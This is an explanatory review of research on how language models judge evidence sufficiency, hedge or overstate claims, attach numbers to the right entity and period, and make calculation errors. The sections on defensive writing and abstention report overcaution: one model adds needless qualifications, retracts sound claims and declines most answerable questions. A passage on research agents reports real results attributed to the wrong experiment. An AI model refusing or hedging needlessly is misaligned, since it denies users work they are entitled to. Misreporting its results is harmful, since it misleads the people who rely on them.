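A stricter test removes the evidence and checks whether the model declines to answer. The rest of the input should stay on topic, or the model could pass just by detecting that the documents are irrelevant. In an example from *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a system needs two passages to find out when the director of *Parasite* was born: one that names Bong Joon-ho and one that gives his year of birth. The insufficient version keeps the first passage but replaces the second with one that doesn't contain the year.

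For ordinary search results, someone first has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the retrieved text. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, and the text may even be wrong. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the text is sufficient.

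Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition correctly to 93% of 115 examples that people had labelled. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three datasets and examined how models answered them. The models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Even with insufficient context, models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by guessing on questions with few possible answers. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing every question that has insufficient context. In a system that cites its sources, however, a correct guess may come with a citation that doesn't support it.

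Those models are two years old, and newer ones can be much better at abstaining. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 questions about satellite images that the available evidence can't answer, and each model tried each question three times. Ten models each correctly abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. In the forensic study by Das and colleagues, the human reviewers approved nothing in the evidence from one phone as a reportable fact, but the three models still produced 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported.

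*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) doesn't treat every verdict given without evidence as an error, because a model may answer from memory. The prompt also affects how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user raised the abstention rate of the open model gpt-oss by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. But the user also asked the model to confirm a claim, and that request may explain the rise just as well as the insistence does.

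Graders also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a classifier that counts explicit uncertainty and complaints about missing context as abstaining, so an answer that gives a date and adds "I am not sure" might count.

The test's main limitation for detecting overstatement is that it is all or nothing. The drug study contains evidence about pain, so a model is right to answer. A more relevant test would delete only "over six weeks" and check whether the model makes up a duration or describes the effect as lasting.

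### Saying less than the evidence allows

A model could avoid every overstatement by hedging every claim. Given the drug study, it might write that "the evidence does not establish whether the drug is linked to pain". That would be wrong, because the study did find an association. The model could fairly add that the study doesn't show the drug caused the difference.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a change defensive when it narrows or questions a claim and nothing in the writer's material supports doing so. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph. In paragraphs that analysed results, the papers' own authors had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared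 with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra.

In a second task, which was closer to answering from sources, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. GPT-6 Astra again added the most, with 0.52 per 100 words in the analysis of results, while no other model exceeded 0.12. Its prompt for this task didn't mention review.

The wording of the request made a large difference. No model added qualifications beyond the level of the originals when asked only to polish a paragraph. GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many qualifications when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as when asked for one that would survive review. In the 2025 study of summaries, most models drew broader conclusions when told to be accurate. The tasks differ, but asking a model to be accurate clearly isn't a dependable way to get claims of the right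 strength.

GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, and no other model retracted more than 1%. Two PhD students checked a sample of its changes, from rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, against the full papers. They agreed that 28 of 48 changes to claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. In one of the unnecessary changes, the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores did show that one group of summaries was simpler. The students also judged 60 qualifications that three models had added, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

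When the researchers removed only the qualifications from the rewrites, the AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 on a ten-point scale. Some content was lost with them, which may explain part of the drop. Four human readers found the heavily qualified rewrites harder to read. Training a model on an AI judge's scores could therefore reward needless hedging.

### Penalising both errors

Let *e* be the strength that the evidence allows and *a* the strength of the model's claim, both on the same scale. A test can charge for errors in either direction:

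loss = *w*₁ × max(0, *a* − *e*) + *w*₂ × max(0, *e* − *a*).

The weight *w*₁ sets the penalty for overstating a claim, and *w*₂ sets the penalty for understating it. Overstating a medicine's benefits may be the greater danger for a patient choosing a medicine, while understatement may be worse in a safety warning.

The test also needs both strong and weak sources. Suppose a model always answers at strength 1. If every source in the test supports an answer of strength 1 but no stronger, the model's loss is zero and it looks perfect. If half of the sources support an answer of strength 3, its loss is 2*w*₂ on each of those.

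The same trade-off applies to abstaining, and *EarthRecord* shows how much the choice of penalty matters. On 41 answerable questions that required a map, with three attempts at each, the reported percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but it declined more than half the time. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points, GPT-6 Sol has the higher score when

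88 − 25*c* > 50 − *c*,

which means that *c* is below about 1.6. Anyone for whom a wrong answer costs more than 1.6 right ones should prefer GPT-6 Astra. Some of its refusals were avoidable, since Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 recognition questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined correctly in all three attempts.

A single score doesn't show whether a model's errors are unsupported answers or needless refusals, so it is better to publish a rate for each, as *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) recommends.

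### When people disagree about a fair inference

All these tests assume that someone can judge how much the evidence supports, and people don't always agree. Most graders would probably accept "older adults" as a paraphrase of "adults over 65". "The drug reduced pain" goes too far if the source sentence is the only evidence, but it may be fair if the full paper describes a well-run randomised trial. Two graders can therefore disagree because one has read more, and giving both the whole paper resolves that.

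Explanations are harder to test. In the study of defensive writing, the two students checked 15 changes to claims that interpreted a result. They agreed that six changes were warranted and four were unnecessary, but did not agree on the other five. Both had read the same papers, so they disagreed about how much interpretation the results supported.

Overstated claims also seem harder to label than supported ones. Liao and colleagues tried an LLM judge, giving it only the sheet of results. When two other students checked a sample of its labels, they agreed with nine of its 12 "supported" labels and none of its 12 "overstated" ones. The researchers drew no conclusions from the judge's labels.

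Majority voting would hide such disagreements. James and colleagues keep every individual score for training and average them for testing, which puts disputed claims near the middle of the scale. An average of 0.5 can mean either that every grader found the claim slightly overstated or that half found it fair and half found it badly exaggerated. Publishing the individual scores lets readers tell these cases apart. A test could then penalise a model heavily only for claims that nearly all graders consider too strong or too weak.

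## Combining numbers from different sources

Many answers contain figures that appear in no source because the model calculated them. Growth rates, totals and averages are often calculated this way. Before calculating, the model has to find every figure it needs, copy each one exactly, establish what each refers to and decide whether the figures can be combined. A mistake in any of these steps will usually make the answer wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

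### One pair of figures, three growth rates

Suppose a user asks how fast a company is growing. Source A gives revenue of $4.2bn for the year to June 2025, including $0.3bn from a subsidiary the company bought that year. Source B gives €3.6bn for calendar 2024.

| Treatment | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the currencies | 4.2 / 3.6 | 16.7% |
| Convert at $1.08 to the euro | 4.2 / 3.888 | 8.0% |
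| Convert and leave out the subsidiary | 3.9 / 3.888 | 0.3% |

The 16.7% is meaningless because it compares dollars with euros. The 8.0% includes growth from acquisitions, while the 0.3% is an attempt to isolate the growth of the business the company already had. Both depend on the exchange rate, which neither source gives. At $1.04 to the euro, the 8.0% would become 12.2%.

None of the three is an annual growth rate, because both periods include July to December 2024. Those six months cancel out when one revenue figure is subtracted from the other:

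A − B = revenue in January–June 2025 − revenue in January–June 2024.

The $0.312bn difference is therefore a change between two half-years, but the calculation divides it by a full year's revenue. If the company earned half of its 2024 revenue in the first six months, revenue grew by 0.312/1.944, or 16.0%, between the half-years, about twice the calculated 8.0%.

Subtracting the subsidiary's revenue only from source A's figure would make growth look too low if the company bought it in September 2024, because source B's figure would then include some of the subsidiary's revenue too.

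A figure's number binding is the entity, quantity, period, unit and scope it refers to. Source A's figure is the company's revenue in US dollars for the year to June 2025, including the new subsidiary. Source B's figure clearly matches it only on entity and quantity. The model should look for the company's revenue in US dollars for the year to June 2024 before it calculates a growth rate.

### A total needs every item

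*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that depend on many documents. One was "What is the average number of goals per football World Cup?", with Wikipedia pages on all 22 tournaments as the sources. The correct answer is about 123.64.

| What the model received | Tournaments covered | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages that best matched the question | 13 | 1,739 / 13 | 133.8 |
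| As many documents as fitted in its input | 8 | 954 / 8 | 119.25 |

Both times, the model, o3, correctly averaged the figures it had. The correct average implies that the nine tournaments missing from the first calculation had about 109 goals each, so leaving them out raised the result by ten goals.

How much a missing item matters depends on the calculation. A count or a sum of positive amounts will be too low. An average may shift only slightly, and a maximum stays right unless the missing item was the largest. A sum or count needs every item, and even a good search will probably miss at least one when there are many. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each needed page, independently of the others, it finds all 22 pages 32% of the time (0.95^22). With 350 pages and a 99% chance for each, it finds them all about 3% of the time.

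The model may also be unable to detect missing information. Koshorek and colleagues gave a commercial system from OpenAI 350 invented hotel pages, and it answered 18.4% of the questions correctly. The system could search repeatedly, but the researchers suggest that the model can't detect when it has searched enough.

Their own system reads every document in advance, extracts the same fields from each into a database table, and turns the user's question into a database query. Using GPT-4o and a prepared list of fields, it answered 89.9% of the hotel questions correctly, compared with 33.1% for o3 with ordinary retrieval. When a model drew up the list of fields, the score fell to 51.8%. In a test on financial documents, the model's description of one field didn't specify a unit, so one million and one billion both went into the table as "1".

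Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable RAG*, avoid most of this preparation. Their agent runs on GPT-4.1 and builds named sets of documents while it works on a question. Ordinary software then counts and adds values across each whole set and reports how many documents yielded a value. On the 350 hotel pages, the agent scored 56.0 without preparation and 62.4 with a light index. In the same test, the system from Koshorek and colleagues scored 46.6 with a model-made list of fields.

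The software accurately counts the items in the set the agent has built, but that set may be wrong. If a filter for hotels with a swimming pool misses the pages that say "indoor pool", the count will be too low.

### Copying the number

A model can introduce errors even when it only has to copy a number into its answer. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) tested an agent that turned questions about crime in Chicago into database queries and then described the results in plain English. The agent used the open model gpt-oss-120b. In one case the query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer said 2,158,806. Of the 849 answers for which the query had returned a single whole number of at least 1,000, only 399 (47%) repeated the number exactly.

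The 47% is an average of two different periods. In the earlier runs, 110 of 560 answers (20%) repeated the number exactly. In the later runs, all 289 did. The researchers had not changed the agent's code in between. The model's host may have changed how it ran the model, but the researchers could not confirm this. They had also tested different versions of the agent and its prompt one after another, so they can't separate the effects of those versions from changes over time. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often models miscopy numbers, but it does show that a serious copying fault can appear and disappear without the developer noticing a cause.

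Rao and colleagues suggest having software check that every number in an answer appears in the query's results. This would have caught the wrong number of arrests, but it would not catch a correctly copied number that refers to something else.

### Right number, wrong account

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested for that error with 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

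The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model wrote search queries, quoted the lines it needed from the results, chose formulas and wrote a short report with citations. Ordinary software ran the searches and did the arithmetic. A scoring program then checked the numbers in the reports in three ways:

- Value: the digits match the cited source, or, for a derived figure, the inputs match and the arithmetic is right.
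- Binding: the number refers to the entity, quantity, period, unit and scope that the report gives for it.
- Support: the source is authoritative and up to date, and backs both the number and its binding.

The 256 shares pass the value check and fail the other two.

| Model | Numbers scored | Value right | Binding right | Value right, binding wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
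| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

Depending on the model, 68% to 82% of the numbers that failed at least one check had the right value but the wrong binding, which Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account". Their definition is broad enough to include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Excluding results that failed only for that reason, the share is 54% to 72%, still the largest group of errors.

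The models made errors about what a number measured, which period it covered and what unit it was in. Claude reported $4,892 million as all of ExxonMobil's debt due within a year, but that figure covered only long-term debt due within a year. The total was $4,955 million, which included some bank loans. DeepSeek gave a figure from Microsoft's first-quarter report as its financial year-end figure. Claude also read $542 in a JPMorgan filing as thousands of dollars and reported $0.54 million.

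Sometimes the text around a number doesn't show its unit. Investment managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars in filings made before 3 January 2023, and in dollars from that date on. The lines of holdings that the models read showed no unit, so a model that compared two quarters on either side of the change without knowing the rule could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

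Questions about group totals were the hardest, with only 42% to 49% of the numbers bound correctly. They made up 11% of the test but produced 44% of the "wrong account" errors, and in half of those errors the model gave one firm's holding as the group's. These rates are uncertain because the test had only nine groups. Incomplete retrieval probably contributed to the errors. In a separate trial with standard queries, the search found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions.

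In 37 cases the binding was wrong but the number still matched the correct answer. For example, one question was about a limit in Apple's 2022 pay disclosures, and the model took 50% from the 2024 document. The limit was the same in both years, so checking only the final answer would have missed the error.

The exact rates depend heavily on the scoring program. An early version put Claude's rate of correct binding at 70.8%, but the same answers scored 93.8% after the researchers fixed the program's errors. A financial analyst later checked 360 of the numbers by hand. Weighted to represent all the scored numbers, the analyst's verdicts put the rate of correct values at 99.7% and the rate of correct bindings at 88.0%. This supports the broad finding that these models rarely miscopied a number but attached about one in eight to the wrong thing.

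### Real results from the wrong experiment

Research agents that run their own experiments make similar mistakes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that nine AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, wrote about 15 open scientific problems. The agents' code and result files were available, so the researchers could look for the origin of each number.

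The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six weren't in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong result. After adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample, that share is 81%. The other six weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have taken a number from earlier literature or calculated it without saving it.

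One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a single run's result as the average of three runs. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but that number matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Checking a number by searching the files for it is almost useless, because the files contain so many numbers. This method accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also found a match for 88% of values that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by changing the last digits.

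Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around each match in the files, then tests whether ten slightly altered numbers would match just as well. It certified 85 numbers as traceable, only about a quarter of the total, and 78 of those (92%) were also traceable according to the human labels. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too, so failing this check is not evidence that a number is wrong.

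Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the numbers, using the three best matches from the files. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. Evidently, the same resemblance that misled the agent can also mislead an LLM judge.

The study covers one benchmark, and both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team. The numbers came from the agents' own files rather than web pages. But a retrieved report with 20 tables poses much the same problem, since the number the model needs may be among many similar ones.

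### Definitions that don't match

Combining two accurate figures can give a wrong result if their publishers or the model defined the quantity differently. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that used GPT-5 to query a large database of armed conflicts. The system ran several queries in parallel and interpreted the question separately for each one.

| What the queries should share | One query | Another query |
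|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "political violence" | Uses the database's broad category of disorder | Uses a list of event types, such as battles |
| Size of the conflict | Counts events | Adds up deaths |
| Period | From April 2023, with no end date | April 2023 to December 2024 |
| Country | Sudan only | No restriction |

Each query would run and return a number, but if the system compared two of these numbers, the difference could come entirely from the definitions.

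An added step compares the queries and rewrites those that don't match. On ten topics, GPT-5 then rated how consistently the queries treated the concepts they shared. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.55, which still leaves many mismatches.

They also checked 50 numerical claims by hand and found no query that retrieved substantively wrong data, although they were unsure about three. Five of the claims still didn't match the table they cited. Checking claims one at a time can't show whether two correct figures are comparable.

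### Where the errors arise

*FinDeepIndicator* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown by stage. Its researchers took 300 failed attempts by AI agents to calculate financial indicators, 100 from each of three setups, and recorded the first error in each:

| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Extracted the wrong data | 50.1% |
| Lacked a figure it needed | 19.8% |
| Used the wrong period | 10.2% |
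| Converted units wrongly | 7.6% |
| Used the wrong formula | 8.6% |
| Made an arithmetic or rounding error | 2.6% |
| Reported something other than what the question asked for | 1.0% |

The first four rows add up to 87.7%, so most of these attempts failed before the agent chose a formula. Many of the extraction errors would count as misread evidence in Huang and colleagues' scheme. Recording only the first error undercounts later ones, because an attempt in which the agent took the wrong row and then miscalculated counts only as an extraction failure.

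Zhu and colleagues also recorded the earliest stage at which each error was visible. They don't publish totals, but in the Point72 case the error was first visible at extraction, when the model quoted the line with 256 shares. An error that first appears at extraction may have an earlier cause, since a model can't quote the right line if the search never returned it.

In the AI-written papers, many of the errors probably arose when the agent wrote up results it already had. An LLM judge found that the papers failed 38% of the checks on whether reported numbers could be traced to recorded results, but only 1% of the checks for values typed into the code in place of real results. Better retrieval would do little to prevent write-up errors, because the agent already has the right numbers in its files.

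### Why good citations give weak protection

An answer about the company's revenue could give any of the three growth rates (16.7%, 8.0% or 0.3%) with the same citations to sources A and B. Both citations would lead to the correct pages, and the reader would find $4.2bn on one and €3.6bn on the other, but neither page contains any of the rates.

Citations can support a derived figure that no source states, as they did for George Harrison's age in the example from Rashkin and colleagues. Deriving the 8.0% takes more than subtraction, because the reader would also have to know the exchange rate, accept the treatment of the subsidiary and overlook the overlapping periods. The cited pages don't resolve any of these issues.

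Automatic support checks don't solve the problem. A strict check could reject every derived figure, including the sound ones, because no passage states the result, while a lenient one might pass all three growth rates because both inputs appear in the sources.

### What a checkable figure must show

A reader can check a derived figure only if the answer shows how the model got it. For the 8.0%, that would mean the following:

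| What to show | In the revenue example |
|---|---|
| Each input as printed, with its exact place in the source | $4.2bn in source A, €3.6bn in source B |
| The binding of each input | Year to June 2025, including the subsidiary; calendar 2024 |
| Coverage | Both figures found; for the World Cup average, 13 of 22 tournaments |
| Conversions and adjustments, with their sources | $1.08 to the euro, the date or period of that rate and who published it; subsidiary not removed |
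| The formula | 4.2 / (3.6 × 1.08) − 1 |
| Remaining mismatches | The periods share six months |

The answer should also say that the model calculated the figure, so the reader doesn't look for it on the cited pages. Most readers won't need the whole table, so the answer could put it behind a link. The mismatches belong in the text because they can change what the figure means.

*NumTrace* keeps a similar provenance record for each number. The record contains the exact source passage, the number's binding as stated in the report, its binding in the passage, and any calculation with its inputs. A program can use the record to repeat the calculation and compare the two bindings. Zhu and colleagues propose that a system should release a number only when its record shows the right binding.

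Recording what each figure refers to is fairly practical for company accounts, because many US filings contain machine-readable tags that give each figure's entity, quantity, period and unit. Ordinary web pages seldom have such tags, so a model would have to infer these details from the text, and it could make the same mistake in the record as in the answer.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes putting the check in the software that displays the answer. The model links each number to an entry in a structured dataset, and the software compares the two under a stated rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place. The software marks only the numbers that pass, so the model can't mark its own numbers as verified. But the check could pass a number linked to the wrong entry. If GPT-6 Astra linked 256 to the entry for one firm's holding, the digits would match,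 and only a reader who saw the entry's description would notice the problem.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having software insert numbers directly from the result files instead of having the model retype them. This removes copying errors, and clearly labelled files make it easier to choose the right number. This method doesn't determine whether two numbers may be combined.

Sometimes the record shows that the calculation shouldn't go ahead. With only sources A and B, a good answer would be:

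> The company's revenue was €3.6bn in calendar 2024. In the year to June 2025 it was $4.2bn, including $0.3bn from a subsidiary the company bought that year. The two periods share six months, so these figures don't give an annual growth rate.

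## Calculation errors and misplaced confidence in computed figures

A model that has the right inputs can still get the calculation wrong, mainly when it works without a calculator or code. People add from the right, so they know each carry before they reach the next column, but a language model writes the answer from the left. Unless it works through the columns first, it has to write the leading digits before it has computed the carries that could change them.

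Training may add to the difficulty. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sums such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1,740. The models learned the leading digit first and the units last, the reverse of the order used for carrying, even when the researchers had them write the digits in reverse. The networks had only about 10 million parameters, though the researchers report similar behaviour in larger ones.

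### Shifted digits and wrong carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 digits long and give just the answer. They gave each model 10,000 sums. All six became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The other is a wrong carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. The units in 11 + 19 add up to 10, so a model that forgets the carry writes 20 instead of 30. In 10 + 19 the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 39 instead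 of 29.

Carry errors and misalignments together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude made mostly carry errors, and the other two models made mostly misalignment errors. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits digits into groups of three and any other length leaves a shorter group at the end.

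The carry errors look largely random. Suppose a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a sum has *n* such carries, the chance of getting them all right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About one column in five has a borderline carry, so two 75-digit numbers have around 15. If *p*, the chance of getting a borderline carry wrong, is 2%, the model gets all of them right 0.98¹⁵ = 74% of the time. Two ten-digit numbers have about two borderline carries, so the chance of getting them all right rises to 96%. The formula leaves out misalignment. Bie and colleagues tested the formula by counting how many borderline carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts fitted well for Gemma 3 27B but less well for several other models, which were less likely to get the last borderline carry wrong.

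Newer models are far better at arithmetic. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 220 problems, either sums of 10 to 1,000 digits or products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All the errors these three made were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of a test that asks for just the answer.

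Frontier models are no longer routinely wrong when they add numbers of the size that appear in company accounts, although Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still describes them as routinely wrong when they add large integers. The remaining errors are hard to spot, since GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), current models' errors were mostly below 0.05%, but one of GPT-6.1 Sol's reached 33%.

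### Financial calculations

Everyday financial questions involve short numbers but more steps. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems such as finding a profit margin or the change in revenue between two quarters. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the true value or within 0.1 of it.

| Method | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 29% |
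| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 72% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 50 | 98% |
| Python code | 100 | 100% |

Mistral-7B gave a number every time but got none of the quarterly changes, yearly changes or gross margins right. Some of its errors reversed the result, such as turning a 9.44% fall in revenue into a 6.83% rise. Ministral 3 8B left out the minus sign in every change it got wrong. GPT-5 made one mistake, giving an average of 24.71 instead of 24.05. Because there were only 50 problems, GPT-5's true accuracy could be as low as about 90%.

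The paper overstates its findings by calling every wrong number "confidently wrong". The researchers had told the models to reply with only the number, so the models could not express doubt. The test therefore measures how often they miscalculate but not how sure they are.

Models also make small calculation errors when they work from supplied documents. In *LIT-RAGBench* by Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), o3 solved every calculation, while GPT-5 and o4-mini mostly chose the right steps but made minor arithmetic errors. In the Japanese version, models often wrote 760 million yen instead of 7.6 billion. The main part of the benchmark has only 54 questions in each language, so it is better for identifying types of error than for estimating how often they occur.

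### What calibration means for a number

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) defines overconfidence as confidence that exceeds accuracy.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out two standard measures. Let *C* be the confidence the model states, and let *Z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

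expected calibration error = average of |*P*(*Z* = 1 | *C*) − *C*|

Brier score = average of (*C* − *Z*)²

Lower values are better for both calibration error and Brier score. Suppose Mistral-7B had stated 95% confidence in each of its 100 financial answers. Since 29 were right, its calibration error would be 0.66 and its Brier score 0.64. If it had stated 29% every time, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.21. The reader still couldn't tell which 29 answers to trust, so a useful confidence score must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

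ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a random baseline, even though their accuracy was reasonable. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its stated confidence can be trusted.

Most answers give a figure without a probability, so readers have to judge how certain it is from the figure alone. The plainest case of misplaced confidence is a wrong value stated without qualification, like the 16.7% growth rate that came from comparing dollars with euros. A figure can also have too many digits. When the model leaves out the subsidiary in the revenue example, a calculator returns growth of 0.308642%, although both sources round revenue to the nearest 0.1 billion. Even "0.3%" is overconfident if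 the inputs allow anything from a clear fall to a clear rise.

A model's 99% confidence ranges are well calibrated if 99% of them contain the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value only 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that models neglect extreme possibilities. Adjusting the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction raised the rate to 99%. These were 2025 models making rough estimates, so the 65% may not apply to figures calculated from documents.

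### Rounding alone can hide the direction of change

The 0.3% growth rate, calculated at $1.08 to the euro, depends on three rounded amounts. Each could be off by up to 0.05 billion in its own currency.

| | Lowest growth | As printed | Highest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later revenue ($bn) | 4.15 | 4.2 | 4.25 |
| Subsidiary ($bn) | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Earlier revenue (€bn) | 3.65 | 3.6 | 3.55 |
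| Growth | −3.6% | 0.3% | +4.3% |

The company could have shrunk or grown. The rounding errors are small compared with revenue but large compared with the difference between the two periods. Let *A* be the later revenue, *S* the subsidiary's share and *B* the earlier revenue, and let Δ stand for the largest possible error in each. When growth is close to zero, the largest error in the growth rate is roughly

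(Δ*A* + Δ*S*) / (*A* − *S*) + Δ*B* / *B* = 0.10/3.9 + 0.05/3.6 = 4.0 percentage points.

Removing the subsidiary makes the growth figure less certain because it brings in another rounded number. With the subsidiary included, growth is 8.0% as printed and between 5.3% and 10.9% after allowing for rounding, so it is at least certain that growth was positive.

It is unlikely that all three rounding errors are at their limits and push the result the same way. If each true amount is equally likely to lie anywhere within its rounding range, the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 1.3 points. Even then, the chance that revenue grew is only about 60%. An answer should say that revenue was roughly flat and that the rounded figures don't show whether it rose or fell.

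This calculation keeps the exchange rate fixed and ignores the six months the two periods share, so the true uncertainty about annual growth is larger. The model may be able to remove most of the rounding error by finding accounts that give revenue in millions. If it can't find them, software can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest inputs, provided the model supplies the possible error in each input.

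### What calculators and generated code gain

Systems can avoid most arithmetic errors by having the model write a short program and letting ordinary software run it. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) describes such a system, FinAgent-RAG. It correctly answered 72.5% of multi-step arithmetic questions about company earnings reports, compared with 56.3% for Corrective RAG running on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.

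Code accounts for only part of the 16-point gain. FinAgent-RAG also has a search component trained on financial text, and it can search up to three times. When the researchers had the model calculate in words instead of code and changed nothing else, accuracy on all questions fell only from 76.8% to 73.1%. In a separate comparison with four search methods, code beat written reasoning by 5.5 to 6.5 points. Code therefore probably contributes between four and six points overall, though it may contribute more on questions with many steps.

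In one of Shu and colleagues' examples, the task is to calculate the annual growth rate of operating expenses that rose from $2,847m to $3,214m over two years. The code used the compound growth formula and got about 6.25%. Without code, the model divided the total growth by two and got 6.45%. The model used the wrong formula but did the arithmetic correctly, although Shu and colleagues call this an arithmetic error. It could have put the same wrong formula into a program.

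Mohsenvand instead keeps the calculation inside the language model. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, does long addition, multiplication or division one column at a time. At each step it receives only three cells of a worksheet, and ordinary software writes down its output and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs are possible. Nothing else carries over between steps, so a model that handles every input correctly never makes a mistake, however long the numbers are. Mohsenvand proved this with the Lean proof checker, and the model passed all 2,446 checks. No finite test can give the same guarantee for a model that also reads its own earlier steps, as models do when they reason in text. The guarantee depends on the surrounding software being correct, and it covers only the arithmetic. The method is also slow, taking seven seconds for a typical division on a laptop.

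### Exact results from the wrong inputs

Tools have nearly solved the arithmetic part of the problem, as long as the model uses them and copies the result correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was by far the most accurate system in the tests by Bie and colleagues, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its result.

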